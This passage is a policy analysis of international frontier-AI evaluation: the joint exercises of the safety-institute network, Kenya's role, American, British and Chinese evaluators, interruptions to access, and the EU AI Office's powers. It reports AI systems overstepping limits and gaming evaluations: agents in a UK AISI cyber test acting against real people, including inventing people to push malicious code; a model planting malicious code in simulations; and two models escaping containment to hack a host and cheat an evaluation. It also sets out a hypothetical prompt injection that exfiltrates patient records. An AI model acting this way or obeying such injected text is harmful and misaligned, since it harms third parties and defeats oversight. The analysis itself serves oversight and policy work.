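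Four projects were extractive collaborations, five were cases of dependent innovation and three were cases of constrained independence. Only two reached a high level of independence: SAfriSenti and a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation. In both, the African team controlled the design and the resources. Three Masakhane benchmarks (Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench) had African-led designs but relied on outside resources, and were only partly independent.

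This finding is weaker than it sounds. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between resources and independence is partly built into their definitions, since independence includes being able to run and repeat a test. Their scale adds to the problem. It defines partial independence as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw, so a project that controlled only its design could hardly have scored higher.

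Some of the researchers' classifications are also debatable. They rated Lelapa AI, a South African company that ran its tests on free Microsoft credits, as having partial control of its resources, but rated AfroBench, which used Google and OpenAI credits, as having none. Lelapa also had venture funding, which may explain the difference, but other researchers might have classified the two differently.

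Whichever definitions are used, none of the five capability-benchmarking projects documented access to computing power beyond the current project, and IrokoBench had to combine five short-term sources of support. A team in that position might be unable to test next year's models, even if it tests this year's well.

### Who ran the models in the joint exercises?

These results could be due to a shortage of resources in Africa rather than a fault in how institutes organise shared tests. To check, Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the Network's ten members did in each of the three published exercises. This gave 29 records rather than 30, because the United States did not take part in the third exercise.

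| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led all or part of an exercise also ran models in it, and other members sometimes did too. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, using Mandarin in the first. In July 2025, France tried a different model and rewrote the instructions for the AI judge, while South Korea tested one model at 11 randomness settings.

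Kenya's role in the design grew between the second and third exercises. It annotated Kiswahili answers in the second, then wrote its own fraud tasks and its own simulated tools for the third. France was the only other member outside the lead institutes to contribute new tasks. Other countries also used Kenya's tasks. Seah and colleagues report that, for the Hindi version, Singapore's team replaced the Kenyan phone company Safaricom and its payment service M-Pesa with Airtel and Airtel Money.

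Four members other than the lead institutes contributed substantially to the design of the July 2025 exercise, and Kenya was the only one of them with no record of running models. Singapore still ran Kenya's tasks, and the lead institutes' framework determined the scoring.

Although Canada is rich, its position was similar to Kenya's. Its institute translated, annotated and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results.

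### Did Kenya and Canada choose these roles?

Kenya and Canada may have run models without the published accounts recording it. The lead institutes may have described their own work more fully than other members', and the first exercise's report credits the other members only with unspecified "input". Official accounts also differ on details. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Japan among the leaders of the July 2025 exercise, whereas Adan and colleagues list Japan as a contributor that ran no models. The Canadian government counts Telugu among its contributions, but Adan and colleagues list only Cantonese and Farsi. These differences make it more plausible that some work went unrecorded, though they don't overturn the main finding.

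Canada probably chose its role. Its institute started with C$50 million over five years and can call on the National Research Council and three national AI institutes, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). It had begun 13 government-directed projects, some of them on benchmarks and evaluations. With those resources, it could almost certainly have tested an open-weight model. Canada also had other priorities in the Network, including research on AI-generated content, which it leads with Australia.

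As far as public records show, Kenya's institute has no dedicated computing power, so it seems more likely that a lack of resources limited its role. But Kenya may also have agreed to specialise in what it could do best. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants about how they divided the work, which could settle the question.

Letting one institute run everything also makes good technical sense, because institutes can get different scores from the same test. In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school maths problems. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that their scores differed by more than five percentage points. The three teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to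 how their software read the model's answers and how much text it let the model write. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

If every member had tested its own language with its own software in the later exercises, discrepancies like these could have hidden the differences between languages. But the three institutes learned about the problem by running the test, getting different answers and fixing the code together. A member that receives finished results from Singapore gets more comparable data but misses that practice.

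### Conditions for fairer joint testing

Adan and colleagues propose conditions that anyone can check against an exercise's published record. They apply them to Kenya's part in the July 2025 exercise:

1. Each participant should lead at least one category of harm or group of tasks, including the scoring. Kenya partly met this condition, because it wrote tasks but did not lead a part of the exercise or set the scoring.
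2. Each participant should get computing power and access to the models directly. Kenya did not, as far as the record shows.
3. The terms of access should be in writing, last for several years and explain how to renew. The public record contains no such terms for Kenya.
4. The tasks should reflect risks in the participants' own countries, and someone should check the AI judges in each language. The exercise partly met this condition. It included Kenya's fraud tasks, but the judges were among the least reliable in Kiswahili.
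5. Participants should be free to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools they helped to build. Kenya's staff were co-authors, but there is no documented right for Kenya to rerun the tests.

The third and fifth conditions would require little of the lead institutes, so there is little reason to leave them out of the next exercise. The right to reuse material may already exist in practice for the multilingual exercise, because Vij and colleagues put its datasets and metrics on Singapore's open-source Moonshot platform. Kenya could repeat the Kiswahili tests on a newer model without waiting for Singapore, if it had the staff and computing power.

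The first condition would be harder to meet in a single exercise. If nine participants each led a part with its own scoring, the results would be hard to compare. Members could instead take turns leading, with help from an experienced institute.

Australia and Japan have already tried a workable compromise for the second condition. In the multilingual exercise, they repeated Singapore's Mandarin and Japanese tests with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups. Kenya could do the same for Kiswahili. It would get practice at running models, and the Network would still have Singapore's results for comparison.

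### What participants gain anyway

An institute can learn a good deal without running a model. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the July 2025 cybersecurity tests. The analysis included searching the agents' logs for repeated dead ends, invented tools and faults in the test environment. In one set of tasks, environment faults appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, so the scores may have understated what the models could do. Someone who has analysed such logs will be better at judging a foreign institute's report.

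The same four Kenyans are listed as contributors to both the multilingual and the agentic reports. This suggests that Kenya kept experience from one exercise to the next, although it would lose much of that experience if two of them took other jobs. In their section of the agentic report, the Kenyan team recommended investing in annotators fluent in Kiswahili, adjusting AI judges to the language and adding more tasks that involve tools. They did not ask for their own computing power there, but a technical report may not have been the right place for that request.

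Members can also influence the Network's methods without running models. When the Network met in Seoul in July 2026, Canada's institute published guidance on what evaluators should share about their tests. Singapore and France wrote guidance on other topics, but UK AISI's account of the meeting lists nothing comparable from Kenya.

A small institute may be able to do more by bringing in outside researchers. Australia did this for the agentic exercise, using researchers from the national science agency, a university and several private organisations. Kenya's institute could look for similar help from African groups such as Sunbird AI and Lelapa AI, which have already run their own evaluations.

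Kenya's stated aims for the Network were partly diplomatic. At its launch in November 2024, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said it would help members share knowledge and avoid fragmented governance (KBC, *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*). Membership has done more for those aims than for independent testing. In September 2026, Kenya also signed a declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI, research and applications (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). If that cooperation came to include testing, Kenya could get access to models directly from a developer. The joint exercises have not documented Kenya having such access.

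## Can a state trust an evaluator that answers to another government?

The best-known AI institutes are government offices, and they work for their own governments first. NIST, for example, wrote in a February 2026 statement about the Network that the American institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement. A health ministry in another country might therefore suspect the institute of favouring American companies. It might also worry that the evidence will stop if an institute loses access to new models, and that foreign officials are choosing which dangers to study without being accountable to the people affected.

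So far, interruptions to testing are better documented than bias in the results.

### American tests of Chinese models

The American institute, called CAISI until autumn 2026, has an obvious conflict of interest when it tests Chinese models, because its government wants American companies to stay ahead. The findings of its first such evaluation, in 2025, all suited Washington. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better on nearly all of them, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use, were much easier to jailbreak or hijack, and repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.

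Later results were more mixed. In December 2025 CAISI published scores showing that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GPT-5 on one maths competition by 93.1% to 91.8%. In May 2026 it found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). CAISI would have had little reason to publish that finding if it only wanted to put buyers off Chinese models.

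The May evaluation also gives enough detail for an outsider to examine the method. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published results to check that it had set the model up properly. These are some of the scores:

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
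| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition maths | 96% | 95% | 96% |
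| SMT 2025 | Competition maths | 96% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI used item response theory, a technique from exam marking, to combine the results. Each model gets an ability score and each task gets a difficulty score, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between the two scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. A gap of 200 points triples the odds of success, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus should succeed about 75% of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

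A single ability score hides how much the gap between two models varies from test to test. On the five science and maths tests, DeepSeek's simple average is 90.6%, slightly above the 88.8% for Opus 4.6. On the other four, DeepSeek averages 49% and Opus 62%. An evaluator that reported only science and maths could truthfully say that DeepSeek had caught up with Opus. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains, including cyberattacks. Those weights are reasonable for a national security agency, but a ministry buying software to summarise patient notes has no reason to use them.

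CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it probably didn't choose them because DeepSeek did badly on them. But CAISI built two of the three benchmarks on which DeepSeek did worst, and outsiders can't rerun PortBench because CAISI has kept it private. Keeping it private does guard against leaks into training data. If the public tests had leaked, DeepSeek would do better on them than on the private ones, and its results roughly fit that pattern. The same pattern could also appear if CAISI's own tests happened to suit American models, and a foreign reader can't tell which explanation is right.

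Other estimates provide a rough check on CAISI's figure of eight months. DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its own technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The British estimate from July 2026, which also covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, was four to seven months on cyber tasks. Stanford University's AI Index measured the gap in performance instead of time and put it at only 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). These figures cover different skills, so they can't be compared exactly. CAISI's lag is the longest of the three, but not by much. If national bias affected it at all, the effect was probably a few months, which might matter to an investor but would hardly change a hospital's choice of software.

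### Weak, dangerous or both?

In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, just before its planned open-weight release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on a set of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. It never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, the weakly defended network that Mythos Preview was first to beat, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

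The institutes called their results preliminary and estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the American models averaged 76.2% on the Chrome test, but that the institutes did not name them. A buyer therefore cannot look up how well any particular American model attacks software, as it can for Kimi K3.

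A bigger limitation is that the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards turned off and compared them with a Chinese model whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. This compares the models' abilities fairly, but not how useful each would be to a criminal. The American think tank CNAS (2026) had argued in June that Washington should assess what Chinese systems can do, and not just how far behind they are. That is also better for relying states, because a ministry with no AI industry to protect needs to know that a downloadable model can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network by itself, and doesn't need to know which country is ahead.

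American bias is hard to correct for because it could run in either direction. If Chinese models look weak, foreign buyers may choose American ones, and if they look dangerous, Congress has a reason to restrict them. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called China's open-weight releases a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence. It also warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Hidden behaviour is a real concern, but no ordinary test could prove this warning wrong, and it applies equally to American models that other countries can't inspect. A ministry should give it less weight than a measured result.

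When the Trump administration expanded CAISI's voluntary tests of American models in 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what standards the center would apply.

Britain's conflict of interest is different. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that UK AISI could act as an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower, but points out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and so depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. It also has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. These ties might tempt it to soften an embarrassing result. Yet on September 28, 2026, while its access to OpenAI's next models was in doubt, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attempts to plant malicious code in other people's software more often than earlier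 OpenAI models. That is some evidence of independence, though outsiders cannot see what the institute chose not to publish.

### Chinese evaluators and China's offers

A state that distrusts American tests can look at Chinese ones, but it should ask the same questions about them. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs a platform that tracks models from 15 developers for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, from late 2025, which rated OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models as consistently low-risk but found spikes of high risk in early versions of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The American models were among the most capable, so their low ratings presumably reflect better safeguards.

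This result is more convincing because it was unfavorable to Chinese companies. It also fits CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak. Agreement between evaluators from rival countries is better evidence than a joint British and American report, in which two governments present a single set of tests. The ratings are out of date. *AI Safety in China* reports that by August 2026 Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

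Chinese evaluators may face pressure from their own government too. *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* (Li, 2026) reports that officials embraced Kimi K3 as proof of Chinese innovation, while some Chinese developers were far less convinced. A Chinese organisation that published a damning test of such a model would publicly contradict those officials. There is no evidence that Concordia has held anything back for this reason, but a ministry can't rule it out, just as it can't with an American agency.

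China also offers developing countries free models and a larger role in writing the rules. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Brazil, Russia and South Africa, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative based in Shanghai. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an article from the South African Institute of International Affairs, argues that the organisation helps position Beijing as a rule-maker. The article treats open-weight models as a real gain for poorer countries, because Washington can't switch off a model they have already downloaded. But such a model still runs on someone else's chips, and Chinese companies have begun to hold back their best systems. China had introduced new export controls on AI by October 2026, although Concordia does not expect them to end open-weight releases.

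Open weights help with trust as well as supply. Any university with suitable computers can download the model, repeat a published test and check whether the evaluator reported it accurately, which is impossible with an unreleased American model that only two governments have seen.

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that including developing countries means enabling them to "genuinely evaluate models", not just inviting them to sign declarations. It also recommends clauses in cooperation agreements to prevent lock-in. The report describes China more favorably than the United States. It says the United States shapes AI governance through its companies, export controls and safety standards, while China provides "action-oriented guidance", but it also counts China's framework among the outside pressures on poorer states.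 A ministry could apply the report's recommendations to Chinese suppliers by asking for the test code and data along with the model, and for the right to switch to another supplier.

### What if an American and a Chinese evaluator disagree?

American and Chinese evaluators don't appear to have published conflicting results from the same test of the same model, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the health ministry wants to run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, to keep patient records in the country. The ministry will use the model as an assistant that reads letters from outside clinics. Someone could hide an instruction in a letter telling the assistant to send patient records to a stranger. An American institute reports that the model obeyed 60% of such instructions, and a Chinese evaluator reports 12%.

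The American and Chinese results could both be correct, so it would be a mistake for an official to assume that each side was exaggerating and settle on a figure in the middle. The American team may have downloaded the model and rewritten its attacks until they worked, while the Chinese team may have tried a standard list of attacks once each on the developer's hosted service, which filters out suspicious text. The ministry will run its own copy without that filter, so the American test is closer to what the ministry plans to do, whatever the American government's motives.

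The official should then ask whether the ministry would act differently depending on which figure was right. Even at 12%, an attacker who sent ten different letters would have about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.88¹⁰), if the attempts were independent. The ministry should therefore require a person's approval before the assistant sends records anywhere, whichever evaluator is right.

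The disagreement would matter more if the ministry were choosing between this model and an American one that obeyed 25% of hidden instructions. The Chinese model would be safer if the 12% figure applied, but much less safe if the 60% figure did. Because the ministry can download the model, it could ask a local university to try 50 of the attacks on the exact set-up it plans to use. About six should succeed at the lower rate and about 30 at the higher one, so even this small trial would distinguish between them. With a closed model, the ministry would have to ask both evaluators for their logs. If neither shared them, planning for the 60% figure would be safer.

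Testing cannot settle every disagreement between evaluators. One might mark a model down for repeating Beijing's position on Taiwan while another marks a different model down for rejecting it, even though they may agree completely about what each model wrote. The ministry would have to decide for itself what it wanted a model to say.

### Can a relying state count on the tests continuing?

In June 2026 the United States imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that essentially banned foreigners from using them, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The government cited a risk of jailbreaks. Anthropic thought the problem was probably narrow, but suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered American officials more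 early access. A foreign hospital that had moved its assistant to Fable 5 would have temporarily lost access to the model, regardless of its test results.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The restrictions soon affected evaluators too. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving UK AISI access beforehand. ITPro reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. According to the Financial Times, as cited by ITPro, Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the institute while giving similar American organisations access.

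Anthropic may not have had much choice in limiting Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. It said at the launch that it was working with the US government to expand access. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the stated aim was to secure American systems first. The public reports don't establish whether the request came before Anthropic's decision.

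The White House withdrew the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report, but it was 40 days counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra shortly before OpenAI released it in early September, so it did not lose access to everything. But for weeks, a ministry waiting for a British test of Anthropic's strongest model would not have received one, and neither the ministry nor the British government could have compelled it.

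During part of the same period, UK AISI was not running its riskiest cyber tests, for a separate reason. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, investigators counted a total of 19 actions by agents against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

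UK AISI had given the agents open internet access and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models became more capable. Nobody was monitoring the tests live. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its limits. The institute stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert, later published these failings, and planned an outside review by METR.

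UK AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and changing how it designed its tests. The December test on Zero Energy shows that it is running demanding cyber evaluations again. UK AISI has also studied why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that Anthropic did its own analysis.

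The pause should reassure a ministry somewhat, because an institute that stops testing when it finds a danger and publishes its own errors is easier to trust than one that never reports a problem. The White House's request is more troubling, because it was unrelated to the quality of British testing and UK AISI could not prevent another.

Earlier results remain useful during an interruption. If a model broke into a simulated network in April, that finding still holds after a state loses access to new results in September. The danger is that officials will assume a new model is similar to the last one, or take the absence of a warning as a sign that it is safe. A ministry could instead record that nobody it trusts has tested the new version, and keep its hospitals on the old one where the supplier allows it.

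A second evaluator helps only if the same government can't cut off both. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 when UK AISI could not, but METR is American and also depends on developers for access. Tests of open-weight models are much harder to interrupt, because evaluators keep their copies. That gives a cautious ministry some reason to prefer an open-weight model for important services, even if a closed one scores somewhat higher.

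### Who decides which risks count?

An honest, competent institute with ample access to models can still fail to test what another country needs to know. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking included a "CCP alignment score", which measured how often the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The average was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and lower in Spanish and Arabic. The score is useful to a school system considering the model, particularly one that teaches in Chinese. But CAISI included no matching score for American government positions. An education ministry in Africa might want both scores, or might care much more about how the model describes the history of the ministry's own country.

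Citizens also have no way to hold a foreign institute to account. If UK AISI overlooked a danger that later harmed British patients, British MPs could question the minister responsible for the institute, but Zambian MPs could not question that minister if the danger harmed Zambian patients.

SAIIA defines sovereignty as the ability to choose one's dependencies rather than have them imposed. By that standard, a ministry can use a British cyber test without giving up sovereignty, as long as it could use another source or reject the British advice. It would give up much more by formally recognizing British evaluations. But few states are in a strong position to choose. SAIIA reports that fewer than one in ten AI governance frameworks come from the Global South.

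Foreign governments have more say in how a model is judged when the evaluator publishes detailed results. CAISI listed DeepSeek's score on each benchmark, so a ministry can ignore the hacking challenges and give more weight to science, which it couldn't do with only an overall rating.

A state that uses foreign evaluations still makes the final decision itself, which is the usual reply to the sovereignty objection, but this protects people only if someone at home can judge the evidence. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 after at least six of its 67 academic references turned out to be fabricated. Officials had used generative AI to write the draft and had not checked the results. A department that misses invented references in its own policy could also miss a serious caveat in a British test report.

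A health minister could make approvals easier to challenge by publishing a short note with each one. The note would list the foreign tests the ministry relied on and the risks nobody had tested for, and name the official who made the judgement. Parliament could then question that official, even though the testers worked for another government.

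## Can several states share one evaluator?

A government that can't afford to test frontier models alone could share the cost with its neighbours. The European Union already does this through the European Commission's AI Office, which evaluates models for the 27 member states. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) declared an AI safety network in October 2025 and has chosen a city for the network's secretariat. In Africa, researchers have proposed a continental institute.

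| | EU AI Office | ASEAN network, as announced in January 2026 | Proposed African institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The EU's common budget | Malaysia hosts the secretariat; no budget given | No budget given |
| Who can compel access to models? | The Commission, which can fine a developer that refuses | Only members, under their own laws | Only members, under their own laws |
| Who runs tests? | Office staff and outside contractors | No testers named | The institute, with universities and civil society groups |
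| Who sees results? | The Commission, with limits on what it can share | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who decides? | The Commission, for models on the EU market | Each member | Each member |

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how these powers escalate. The office starts by requiring documents from a developer, such as reports on the model and summaries of its training data. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market.

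The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out the conditions on the power to evaluate. The office must consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. It can test a model when the documents leave unclear whether the developer is complying with the law. It can also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access through an API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model) or other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline, and it may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

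A company that refuses access could face a large fine, although accounts of the maximum differ. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 3% of worldwide turnover for non-compliance. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million, whichever is higher, for withholding information or access. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, even 1% would be more than €3 billion.

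The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Christoph reported that the draft would delay duties on high-risk AI systems, possibly until December 2027, but keep the August date for general-purpose models. The Commission started enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, and the consolidated text of July 27 marks no change to Article 92. The detailed rules on access and outside experts took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

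### Who does the work in Brussels

The European Commission's AI Office is small for this job. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Stan put the unit at 36 people in July. On either figure, 27 countries share a unit not much larger than the British institute's technical team in May 2024, and the European unit must also enforce a law.

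Recruitment has also been slow. In early 2026, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had attracted some strong researchers but had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. The office has since appointed the adviser. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a Swiss-founded think tank, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

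The EU AI Office pays outside organisations for some of the expertise it lacks. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million in six lots. Five cover dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and wider effects on society. The sixth supports tests of agents. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* lists the weapons lot at €1.8 million and the cyberattacks lot at €2 million. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, so member states pay through the EU budget and don't have to agree on a separate fee.

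FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the work on weapons. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) sets out a three-year plan involving two partners and three subcontractors. The group will work out how someone might misuse a model to make a weapon. It will also set thresholds, build tests, try to break models' safeguards and regularly brief the Commission on new models and incidents. This gives the office specialists it would struggle to hire, but their knowledge may leave with them when the three years end.

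### Questions first, tests later

The AI Office began enforcement by sending formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first went out on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer more questions than others.

A second round of questions followed a series of accidents. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other companies, and notes that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches. The office then asked both companies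 about every case of a model breaching containment. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office also asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed.

Tests by the EU's AI Office will probably take longer. The office ran models in the Network's July 2025 exercise, but on November 23, 2026 its scientific panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations. The office plans a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work with a developer for an extended period and get access much like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites views on what these evaluators may publish and whether a regulator should grade them. A member state shouldn't yet count on the office for detailed reports on individual models like those from UK AISI.

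Three civil society groups want the office to move faster. Their open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), has support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The groups argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU must be able to check claims about computing use and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

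Access alone may not be enough. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers still largely decide what counts as "safe", which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them visible without forcing every developer to choose the same way. It would also help readers outside Europe, who also struggle to compare one company's thresholds with another's.

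It is also unclear how much member states will learn from any tests. Article 92 does not cover sharing results with national ministries, and the office must protect confidential information. Estonia's health ministry might therefore learn that the Commission was satisfied with a model but not why. It would still have to decide whether the model was good enough for its hospitals.

### Waiting for Mythos

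The EU's attempt to get access to Claude Mythos is the best available evidence on how much a regional body's size helps. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the Commission asked for access for weeks without success, according to its spokesman Thomas Regnier (*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*).

OpenAI gave the Commission access to one of its new models. But according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier responded that the Commission would secure access, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began in August.

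Commission officials then arranged to visit Anthropic in San Francisco in late May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that within days Anthropic had agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing. But the American export restrictions in June interrupted this plan too. On July 1 the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had not yet led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

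By September 10, ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) notes that this was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and three months after selected partners received Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier, but Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that ENISA could not access it for the time being. The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

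For most of those five months the Commission had no legal right to demand the model, so the delay doesn't show that the AI Act failed. ENISA got access less than six weeks after the powers took effect, and the prospect of a formal demand may have helped. But Anthropic had made its offer before the powers existed, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if the Commission used Article 92 against a developer that refused.

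Such a developer might pay a fine or challenge it in court while the Commission still waited for the model. The problem would be worse if the American government forbade the company to share the model, because the company would have to disobey either that government or the Commission. A developer could also keep a model out of Europe, which would weaken the Commission's case for demanding access because the AI Act's duties mainly concern models placed on the EU market.

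Britain could not compel Anthropic either, but it tested a Mythos model months before any EU body did. Having technical staff the company already knew seems to have mattered more than having a market of 27 countries, at least until the White House intervened. A new regional evaluator would probably start without such staff or such a large market.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

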